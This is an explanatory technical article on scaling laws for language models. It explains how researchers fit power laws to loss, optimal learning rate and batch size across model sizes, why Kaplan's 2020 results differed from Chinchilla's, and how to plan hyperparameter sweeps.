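# Fitting Power Laws to Language Model Loss, Learning Rate and Batch Size as Model Size Grows

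## What is being fitted, and for what purpose

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Training a large one occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and developers can rarely afford to do it twice. They therefore train a series of much smaller models of the same design, find the settings that work best at each size, and fit simple formulas to the results. They use these formulas to estimate how well a larger model should perform and which settings to train it with. Researchers call the formulas scaling laws, but they are patterns observed in data and are known to hold only over the range where they have been tested.

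### Model size, data, compute and loss

Model size (N) is the number of trainable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Studies differ on whether to include the embeddings, a table with a list of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study, leaves them out, while *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) counts them. The choice matters most for small models. In the smallest model that Ajroldi and colleagues trained, with 47.6 million parameters, the embedding table has 50,304 entries of 384 numbers each, or 41% of the total. In their largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, the share is 6%. The two counts therefore give different slopes when the same runs are plotted against N.

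The token budget (D) is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, that a model trains on. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter is used for every token, C is roughly 6·N·D. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations per token. Making a prediction takes 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes about 4N more.

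In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, and their data recur below. They used both ordinary data-parallel training, in which many processors share the work of every step, and DiLoCo, in which one or more copies of the model train separately between periodic synchronizations. The layer dimensions they list imply that N includes embeddings, since the smallest model has about 19 million parameters in its layers and 17 million in one embedding table. They set D = 20N, so they trained the 2.4-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens. Under that rule C grows as the square of N, so doubling the model size quadruples the training compute.

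Evaluation loss (L) measures how badly the model predicts text held out from training, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. In the data-parallel runs of Charles and colleagues, the loss falls from 3.485 at 35 million parameters to 2.326 at 2.4 billion, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rises from 3.1% to 9.8%. Giving equal probability to all 32,768 entries in their vocabulary would produce a loss of 10.4. Losses are not comparable between studies that use different text or a different vocabulary.

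### Learning rate and batch size

At each training step, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) takes a batch of text, finds a direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, and moves them in that direction. The learning rate (η) sets how far they move. Most runs raise the rate at the start and lower it towards the end, so η here means the peak value; Charles and colleagues write it γ. The batch size (B) is the amount of text per step. Some authors count it in tokens and others in sequences, so the unit must be given. For example, 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens are 524,288 tokens. The learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, meaning the developer chooses them and training does not adjust them.

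If the learning rate η is too high, the parameters overshoot. In a valley of the loss with curvature k, one step of plain gradient descent changes the displacement x from the lowest point to (1 − ηk)·x. The parameters move closer to the lowest point as long as ηk stays below 2. Above 2, each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, higher up than before. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and η = 0.95, where the loss rises tenfold within two steps before training settles in a gentler part of the valley, with curvature 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95 = 2.11. At still higher rates, training diverges and never recovers. Large runs also show sudden spikes in loss, but whether they arise in the same way is an open question. *K2-V2* (2025), on a large open model, reports ignoring narrow spikes, which often correct themselves,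 and rolling training back only after wide ones.

If the learning rate is too low, the run uses up its tokens before the parameters have moved far enough. At an extremely low rate, progress stops. The K2-V2 team saw the overall size of the parameters stop changing once the rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and suspected that the updates had become too small for the computer's number format.

The direction computed from one batch is a noisy estimate. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, but with D fixed it also leaves fewer steps, since the number of steps is D/B. A run on 48 billion tokens takes about 92,000 steps at 524,288 tokens per batch and half as many if the batch doubles. Too large a batch leaves too few steps, and Charles and colleagues found that the loss of data-parallel training worsened quickly as the batch grew. A batch that is too small makes each step noisy and also leaves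 hardware idle. Ajroldi and colleagues put the best batch for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at about 1.6 million tokens, and remark that even this may be too small to use modern processors fully.

The best learning rate also depends on the batch size, B, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a longer step. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a one-layer toy model. With Adam, the usual family of optimizer for language models, the best learning rate grew as B to the power 0.585, close to the square-root rule common in practice. A learning rate is therefore "best" only for a stated batch size, or when the two are tuned together.

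### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form

y = A·N^α

where α is the exponent and A the prefactor. Multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, wherever on the scale one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log A + α·log N

which is the equation of a straight line, with log N on the horizontal axis, slope α and intercept log A. Fitting a power law thus becomes fitting a line, which ordinary linear regression can do.

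For their data-parallel runs, Charles and colleagues obtained L ≈ 18.129·N^−0.0953. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.0953 = 0.936, a reduction of 6.4%. For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.516 at one billion parameters and 2.355 at two billion. These runs used D = 20N, so the 6.4% reduction comes from doubling both the model and its data. Kaplan and colleagues report a factor of 0.95 per doubling, but their models had as much data as they could use, so their exponent describes the effect of model size alone.

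The best learning rate and batch size also follow power laws, with much steeper slopes. In the same runs, the best learning rate has an exponent of −0.819, so it falls by 43% with each doubling of N, while the best batch size has an exponent of 0.281 and rises by 21%.

The prefactor deserves less attention than the exponent because it is the formula's value at N = 1, a model with a single parameter, and for loss it changes with the vocabulary and tokenization. A falling power law approaches zero as N grows, but a language model's loss cannot reach zero, so many fits add a constant called the loss floor.

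### The lowest loss and the place where it occurs

To tune a model of a given size, developers run a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the hyperparameters under study. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimum as the pair of learning rate and batch size that minimizes the loss for a given architecture, data mix, N and D. Each sweep gives a lowest loss and the settings of the run that reached it. Developers fit the loss law to the lowest losses and the learning-rate and batch-size laws to the best settings. The best settings are much harder to measure than the lowest loss.

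The reason is the shape of the curve. Away from the optimum, loss can depend on the hyperparameters in complicated ways, but Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found that it becomes simple close by. Li and colleagues, who trained 120 models of one billion parameters with different settings, describe a bowl with a flat bottom. Near the best learning rate η\*, with lowest loss L\*, a parabola is a good description:

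L(η) ≈ L\* + k·(log η − log η\*)²

Because the loss rises with the square of the error in the log learning rate, a small error barely raises it. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a 707-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a predicted rate that was too low by 0.21 on a logarithmic scale (19%, if the logarithms are natural) raised the loss by 0.0004. An error about four times as large (0.81) raised the loss about sixteen times as much (by 0.0066), as expected for a parabola.

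The same figures also show why the best learning rate is hard to locate. To find it to within 0.21, a developer must distinguish losses that differ by 0.0004, while the order of the data and the random starting values of the parameters also shift the loss a little. In Lee and colleagues' toy model, the loss hardly changed when η varied several-fold, and their estimates of the best rate scattered visibly although the lowest losses lay on a clean line. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) dropped the flattest parabolas from its learning-rate fit because such curves barely constrain the optimum.

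Predictions for larger models show the same gap. Charles and colleagues fitted their DiLoCo laws to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with the tuned model at 2.4 billion. On average the loss was off by about 1%, the batch size by about 20%, and the learning rate by 20% to 35% depending on the method of fitting. These percentages make the loss law look somewhat better than it is, because loss changes so little with model size. It fell by about 6% between those two sizes, so an error of 1% is a fifth of that change. For the learning rate, the error is between 30% and 60% of the change that the fitted exponents imply. Measured this way, the loss is still predicted more accurately than the learning rate, but by a factor of two or three rather than the factor of twenty that the raw percentages suggest.

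Careful fitting still matters when the optimum is flat, because small differences in loss take a lot of extra training to make up. Yang and colleagues calculate that the gap of 0.0004 is equivalent to 1.2% of the run's compute, and the gap of 0.0066 to 17%.

### The two uses

The hyperparameter laws are used to choose settings for a run that is too large to tune directly. One example is Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that the company Reflection released in November 2026. Only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active on any one token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Trying 42 combinations of learning rate and batch size at that size would have taken about three years on the same processors. Reflection instead built a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion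 active parameters, ran its hyperparameter sweeps on the smaller ones, and fitted a law for the peak learning rate as a function of N, the number of active parameters excluding embeddings. The final run used a peak learning rate of 7.64 × 10⁻⁴.

Developers use loss laws to predict a training run's loss before starting it. They can then judge whether the run is worth its cost and, once it is under way, compare its loss with the prediction. Beam matched its predicted performance on held-out code and web text. Reflection also used its loss law to screen changes to the training recipe. It computed how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new recipe's loss, and treated differences of 5% or less as noise.

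The two uses depend on each other. Ajroldi and colleagues point out that a loss law is accurate only if the runs behind it are well tuned, since otherwise it partly reflects tuning mistakes. For instance, if the larger models in a series are tuned worse than the smaller ones, the fitted line is too shallow. An accurate loss prediction, however, is only weak evidence for a learning-rate law. Because loss changes little near the best learning rate, a model can reach its predicted loss with a learning rate some way from the best one, so Beam's result is better evidence for Reflection's loss law than for its learning-rate law.

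### The steps of the procedure

The developer first chooses the model sizes and a token budget for each. At every size, the developer sweeps learning rate and batch size, finds the best settings, and records the loss they give. The developer then fits power laws to these losses and settings, and tests the laws on a larger model left out of the fit.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, a blog post by lucaslingle, covers the first four at hobby scale. It used five models with 46 million to 2.9 billion non-embedding parameters and tried 42 pairs of learning rate and batch size for each of fifteen combinations of N and D. Regression on the logarithms gave a best learning rate proportional to N^−0.59·D^0.10 and a best batch size proportional to N^−0.09·D^0.30. Collecting the data took about a day. In seven of the fifteen cases the best batch size was the smallest in the grid, so the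 true optimum may be lower and the batch-size exponents are doubtful.

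## How Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws, and what later work changed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They used WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit that contains 22.9 billion tokens. Their laws influenced the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022 a second team reached a different conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and data. Researchers did not explain the difference until 2024, when they traced most of it to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted the parameters of their smallest models and how they had trained them.

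### Three laws without a floor

The 2020 study measured loss against one quantity at a time, under conditions where the others did not limit performance, and fitted a pure power law to each. In the compute law, C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Quantity varied | Fitted law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss falls 5.1% |
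| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss falls 6.4% |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss falls 3.4% |

The first law is the same as L = 11.5·N^−0.076. To fit it, the team trained each model close to convergence. A standard run took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes over the data. The team left out one-layer models and the largest models, which had not fully converged. For the second law, the team trained one 36-layer model on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. D in that law therefore counts distinct tokens, although the model may have read each one several times. For the third law, the team took the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount of compute.

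None of the laws includes a loss floor. Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their range. They also noticed that their laws contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, where the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens near a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, with the scale uncertain by about a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point.

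A fourth formula joined model size and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the two exponents, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar formula for N and the number of training steps to work out how to allocate a fixed compute budget C. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens.

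### Learning rate and critical batch size in the 2020 study

Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a power law to the best learning rate. For most runs they used a rule of thumb that is linear in the logarithm of N:

η = 0.003239 − 0.0001395·log N

The logarithm is natural. The rule gives a learning rate of 0.0013 at one million parameters and 0.00035 at one billion. Each doubling of the parameter count subtracts about 0.0001, which is 7% of the rate at the smaller size and 28% at the larger. A power law would reduce the rate by the same percentage each time. The rule reaches zero at 12 billion parameters, and the team warned that it breaks down above 10 billion. They expected that others could improve it. They also said, without having tested it, that short runs might tolerate higher rates than runs close to convergence.

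They kept the batch at 524,288 tokens for most runs and corrected for its effect afterwards, using an idea from earlier OpenAI work called the critical batch size. Suppose a developer trains the same model to the same loss several times, with a different batch size each time. The number of steps S and the number of tokens D then roughly satisfy

(S/S_min − 1)·(D/D_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest steps that can reach that loss, with enormous batches, and D_min the fewest tokens, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is B_crit = D_min/S_min. Since D = B·S, the relation can be rewritten as

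D = D_min·(1 + B/B_crit) and S = S_min·(1 + B_crit/B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. At a tenth of that size, it needs only 10% more tokens than the minimum but eleven times the minimum number of steps. At ten times the critical size, it needs only 10% more steps than the minimum but eleven times the minimum number of tokens, and so far more compute.

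Kaplan and colleagues found that B_crit depended on the loss reached and not directly on model size. Their fit is B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.76 tokens, which gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. They then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch. This correction is largest for the weakest models. By their fit, a run that ended at a loss of 4 would have needed about a third of the compute it used, and one that ended at 3 would have needed about two thirds.

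The critical batch size, B_crit, is a reasonable compromise between compute and time, not the batch size with the lowest loss. In the relation above, the number of tokens needed always rises with B, so on a fixed token budget the smallest batch does best, if only slightly. An intermediate batch size can be best only if very small batches also raise the loss, which this theory does not predict.

### A different split between model and data

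Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the compute budget question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of their models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. Hoffmann's team also counted embeddings in N and added a loss floor to their formula.

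Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for every run and taken the losses of shorter runs from intermediate points, where the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end there would have lowered its rate by then and reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to each token budget and found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly harmed the result. They suspected that the mismatched schedules in the 2020 study had helped push its estimate towards large models.

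Three estimation methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the best model size as a function of compute, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute increases tenfold.

The team tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ operations. The optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under the team's own. They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and peak learning rate, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. At a much larger scale, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and Gopher scored 60.0%.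 Their budget was about two thirds of the compute at which Kaplan's laws contradict each other.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, and that many developers now deliberately go far above 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have replicated the roughly equal split of added compute between parameters and tokens, though one of them found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

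### Tracing the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that their recommendation worked better, but had not explained why the 2020 fit went wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected errors one at a time. They used 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters and two data sets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. For each of up to twelve compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law relating those sizes to compute.

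| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned at each size, constant rate | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

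The starting value is above 0.73 because Porian and colleagues first reproduced Kaplan's fit as it was before the batch-size correction, when it gave 0.88.

The first cause was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings and, with them, the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every vocabulary entry. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the output layer takes a significant amount. It holds 94% of the parameters that do such computation in Porian's smallest model and 8% in the largest. The old count therefore greatly understated the size and compute of the small models, which steepened the line.

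The second cause was the warmup, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues had fixed it at 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. A model of 5.2 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets only 104 million tokens, so its run would end with the learning rate at 7% of its peak. At that ratio, any model below about 79 million parameters would finish training before the warmup ended. At small budgets, it was therefore better to train an even smaller model for longer, so that the run got past the warmup. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to N tokens, one per parameter.

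The third was optimizer tuning. The reproduction used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. With 524,288 tokens per batch, the 5.2-million-parameter model would train for about 200 steps on its 104 million tokens. Porian and colleagues swept learning rate, batch size and β₂, which controls how long the Adam optimizer averages past squared gradients, on the smaller models. They then used power laws to extend the results to the larger models. With the new settings, the smallest model had a batch of 41,000 tokens and trained for about 2,500 steps.

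Matching the decay to each run, the change that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasized, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.497 without any decay. Decay lowered the loss, especially at larger budgets, but hardly affected the best model size. Because the last row has no decay, the effect of tuning is best measured from the third row, where the long schedule had barely begun to lower the learning rate. Measured this way, the three causes changed the exponent by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.10 on RefinedWeb, though these amounts might differ if the corrections were applied in another order.

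Porian and colleagues also reintroduced the counting error and the long warmup while keeping the tuned settings. The exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. Kaplan's correction for batch size therefore had roughly the same effect as tuning at each model size, and the counting error and long warmup explain most of the remaining discrepancy.

The sweep was limited to models of up to 108 million parameters, with a check at 220 million, and always used 20 tokens per parameter. That fixed ratio could bias the result toward Hoffmann's answer. Porian and colleagues used the sweep's training curves to estimate that ideal tuning for every combination of model size and token budget would move the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value.

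Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They converted Hoffmann's fitted law to Kaplan's way of counting and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78 without any change to training. They did not identify the warmup problem, and their experiments stopped at 4.6 million parameters. In those experiments, which isolated the effect of the learning rate, the exponent was 0.58 with one rate for all model sizes and 0.49 with the best rate for each size.

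### How badly tuned runs tilt the line

If poor tuning raises the loss by the same percentage at every model size, the fitted line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope changes when tuning is worse at one end of the range, as it was with the 2020 settings. In Porian's experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets and made little difference at the largest.

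The effect of mistuning on a loss law is easy to calculate. The data-parallel runs of Charles and colleagues span a factor of 69 in model size and give an exponent of −0.0953. Suppose mistuning raised the loss by 2% at the smallest size, and this excess shrank steadily with the logarithm of model size, reaching zero at the largest. The exponent would become −0.0953 − ln(1.02)/ln(69) = −0.100, and the prediction for a model ten times the largest would be 1.1% too low. If the excess instead grew from zero at the smallest size to 2% at the largest, the exponent would be −0.091 and the same prediction would be 3.1% too high. Mistuning at the largest size causes a larger error because the extrapolation starts there.

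In both cases the points would lie as close to a straight line as before, so the residuals would not reveal the error. In the reproduction of the 2020 setup, for example, the power law for the best model size fitted the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, although the exponent was far off. The curve of loss against compute also nearly coincided with the curve from the fully corrected setup, because the inflated losses of the small models happened to cancel the undercounting of their compute. Extrapolation was a better test, because when Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest losses, it predicted the losses at larger budgets well only for the tuned runs.

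### What survives of the 2020 procedure

Researchers still use Kaplan's basic procedure, but they have dropped the compute split of 0.73 to 0.27 and replaced the learning-rate rule with power laws in N, or in N and D. Some studies, such as the one by Charles and colleagues, still fit pure power laws to loss over limited ranges, but leaving out the floor changes what the exponent means. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's floorless formula to losses simulated from Hoffmann's law, they got a compute exponent of about 0.07, close to Kaplan's. Hoffmann's law has an exponent of 0.16 to 0.18 when the floor is included and all parameters are counted. Pearce and Song therefore recommend doing both, though studies still count parameters differently.

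Part of Kaplan's joint formula has returned. Hoffmann's formula adds one term for model size and one for data, so that the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this fails where a model has far too little or far too much data for its size. Their formula keeps Hoffmann's two terms and floor but raises the sum of the terms to a power, as Kaplan's did:

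L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

In this formula A and B are constants, and k = 1 gives Hoffmann's version. They set the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of N and D, so that poor tuning would not distort the fit. The average error for the largest held-out models fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a second, public set. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's original formula and Hoffmann's to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation in loss and Hoffmann's 78%.

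Developers still use the critical batch size, but they now tend to calculate it from the token budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets it at 22.9·D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. This gives 2.4 million for a run on 48 billion tokens, which the paper then reduces by 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size by restarting OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes. It rose quickly early in training and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens for both models, which supports Kaplan's finding that model size matters little. The 17 million figure is not comparable with Kaplan's 1 to 2 million, because Merrill and colleagues defined the critical size as the largest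 batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. They also tested the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much gradients differ between examples, which Kaplan and colleagues had found to predict the critical size roughly. In the OLMo models, it underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

Researchers disagree about whether small batches are harmless, as the 2020 theory implies. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tuned the learning rate at each batch size and found that the lowest loss varied by no more than 0.001 between 256,000 and 1 million tokens per batch. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that small batches gave lower loss early in training but higher loss later, which contradicts Kaplan's relation. They studied the long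 constant-rate phase of current schedules, but they used the same learning rate for every batch size, so the best batch size they found is conditional on that rate. Porian and colleagues tuned both learning rate and batch size and still found a best batch size below which the loss rose. They suspected that more tuning of β₂ might remove part of the effect, since 0.95, which works well for large batches, had already proved too low for small ones.

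## Planning the training runs

The long warmup and untuned optimizer in Kaplan's 2020 training runs skewed the result, and no later curve fitting could have corrected this. A developer must therefore decide before the first run which model sizes to train and on how many tokens, which learning rates and batch sizes to try, and what to keep constant.

This section uses two published designs as templates. Charles and colleagues studied both DiLoCo, which trains copies of a model separately, and ordinary data-parallel training, but the worked examples below use only the data-parallel runs. Ajroldi and colleagues did their study for OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium that develops language models, and published all their runs.

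| Choice | DiLoCo study, data-parallel runs | OpenEuroLLM study |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | seven, 35 million to 2.4 billion | six, 47.6 million to 1.71 billion |
| Token budget | 20N, so 0.7 to 48 billion | nine budgets, 6 to 300 billion |
| Learning rates | steps of √2 | 0.00025 to 0.004, steps of 2 |
| Batch sizes | powers of 2 | 16 to 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, powers of 2 |
| Warmup | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
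| After warmup | cosine decay to 5% of the peak | constant, then decay to 10⁻⁵ over the last 20% |

The DiLoCo model sizes are 35, 90, 180, 335 and 550 million parameters, and 1.3 and 2.4 billion. The paper's list of models gives the fourth size as 330 million. It also lists 70 million tokens for the smallest model, probably a misprint for the 700 million that the 20N rule gives. Charles and colleagues trained two further models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using predicted settings instead of sweeps.

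### How many sizes, and how far apart

In both designs, each model is on average about twice as large as the next smaller one. The largest model is 69 times the size of the smallest in the DiLoCo study and 36 times in the other.

A wide range of model sizes makes the exponent less sensitive to errors at individual sizes. Suppose the best learning rate is off by 19% at both ends of the range, in opposite directions. If the sizes span a factor of 69, the exponent of a line through the two ends is off by 0.08. If they span a factor of 10, it is off by 0.15. Including sizes in between averages out some of the error and shows whether the points lie on a straight line.

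*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes hyperparameter laws fitted to models of only two sizes, about 5 and 10 billion parameters. Using models this large shortens the extrapolation. But because the sizes differ by only a factor of two, the same errors would shift the exponent by 0.5, and two sizes cannot show whether the trend curves on a log-log plot.

Small models widen the range of sizes in a fit and add little compute. Under D = 20N, a run at 2.4 billion parameters takes about 4,700 times as much compute as one at 35 million. With one run at each of the seven sizes, the largest would use 73% of the total and the five smallest together 6%. The largest size is also the most useful as a test. Ajroldi and colleagues kept their 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the hyperparameter fits to test them, and Charles and colleagues did the same with their 2.4-billion-parameter model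 in one test.

### Fixed or growing token budgets

If every run uses D = 20N, model size determines the token budget, so the fitted laws need only one variable. This suits a developer whose final model will also get about 20 tokens per parameter. But model size and data always grow together, so their effects cannot be separated. In Ajroldi and colleagues' fit, for example, the best batch size grows as N^0.145·D^0.460. Someone with only D = 20N runs would measure a single exponent of 0.605 and might attribute it all to model size, although three quarters of it comes from data. By the same fit, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter needs a batch 2.9 times as large as a law based on D = 20N would predict.

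Charles and colleagues trained some models on 4 and 16 times the usual number of tokens, but they reused the settings they had tuned at 20N. Those runs are therefore evidence about the loss but not about the best settings for those token counts.

With D fixed, differences between model sizes reflect N alone, but the number of tokens per parameter varies widely. On 20 billion tokens, the smallest OpenEuroLLM model gets 420 tokens per parameter and the largest gets 12. The exponent may also change at another value of D. Ajroldi and colleagues instead varied both N and D. Their nine token budgets correspond to between 126 and 6,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and between 3.5 and 175 for the largest. This makes it possible to fit separate exponents for N and D, but it requires a lot of compute. One run of the largest model on 300 billion tokens would take 4.5 times the compute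 of the largest tuned DiLoCo run.

### How fine the grid should be

Both studies space their grids by a constant factor because the fits use logarithms. Without noise, the best run's learning rate is within 19% of the true optimum if that factor is √2, and within 41% if it is 2.

A finer sweep grid helps only until noise hides the differences in loss between neighboring settings. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model of about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five random seeds. At the best settings, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027, nearly all of it due to the seed rather than the limited validation set. At higher learning rates or smaller batches, seed variation was up to three times as large. Yang and colleagues' figures for a 707-million-parameter model imply that moving a factor of √2 from the optimum raises the loss by about 0.001, and a factor of 2 by about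 0.004. If larger models are as noisy as the small one, a single sweep often cannot show which of two neighbors on a √2 grid is better. Both studies therefore smoothed some of their sweep results before fitting.

### Why the best run must not lie on the edge

If the lowest loss in a sweep occurs at the highest learning rate tried, the loss was still falling where the grid ended. The recorded rate is then only a lower bound on the optimum, which could be slightly higher or several times higher. A regression that treats this bound as the optimum gives a biased exponent. The recorded loss is also too high, which distorts the loss law.

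Using the same grid for every model size can easily produce this bias. In the data-parallel runs, the fitted best learning rate falls about 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest. A common grid covering a factor of 16, centered on the middle of that range, would exclude the best learning rates for both the smallest and largest models. The exponent calculated from those two models would then be −0.66 instead of −0.82.

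Charles and colleagues started with a different grid for each model size and extended it until the lowest loss lay at an interior point. Ajroldi and colleagues skipped unpromising combinations, pairing larger batches with larger token budgets, but kept at least 15 points for each N and D and made sure that the best one was not on the boundary. Researchers who can no longer extend the grid can only drop the affected points. When Schaipp (2026) fitted the range of acceptable batch sizes in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, he used only token budgets whose best batch size was inside the sweep. Dropping the edge cases would remove seven of lucaslingle's fifteen points.

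### Saving runs

Full grids are expensive. According to Schaipp, Li and colleagues' public data set contains roughly 3,000 runs, and producing all of their runs took nearly a million GPU hours. Most of these runs serve only to show that another run was better. Schaipp instead fits a formula that also uses the runs with poor batch sizes:

L = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

Here S is the number of steps, and a, b and c are constants. On a fixed token budget, a larger batch B lowers the third term and raises the fourth, so the best batch size lies in between. It grows as D to the power γ/(β + γ). Fitting the formula to the full sweeps in Li's data gave an exponent of 0.566. Fitting it to two randomly chosen batch sizes for each N and D, or 28% of the runs, gave 0.555, while a direct fit to the better of each pair gave 0.210. The learning rate still has to be tuned for every batch size. The formula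 is less trustworthy for loss than for batch size, since the fit to these data gave a loss floor of zero.

Another approach is to choose the runs one at a time. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) assigns each possible run a cost and selects runs under a fixed budget to make the law accurate in the region where the developer will use it. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to hyperparameter laws, assuming that they are power laws in N and D. Runs chosen under that assumption may fail to show where the true relationship departs from a power law.

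### What to hold constant

Some things can stay the same across runs. Ajroldi and colleagues used one data stream, one random seed and one validation set for nearly all of theirs. The choice of validation set matters. The AliceAI team found that its fitted hyperparameter law depended strongly on which data set it used to measure the loss.

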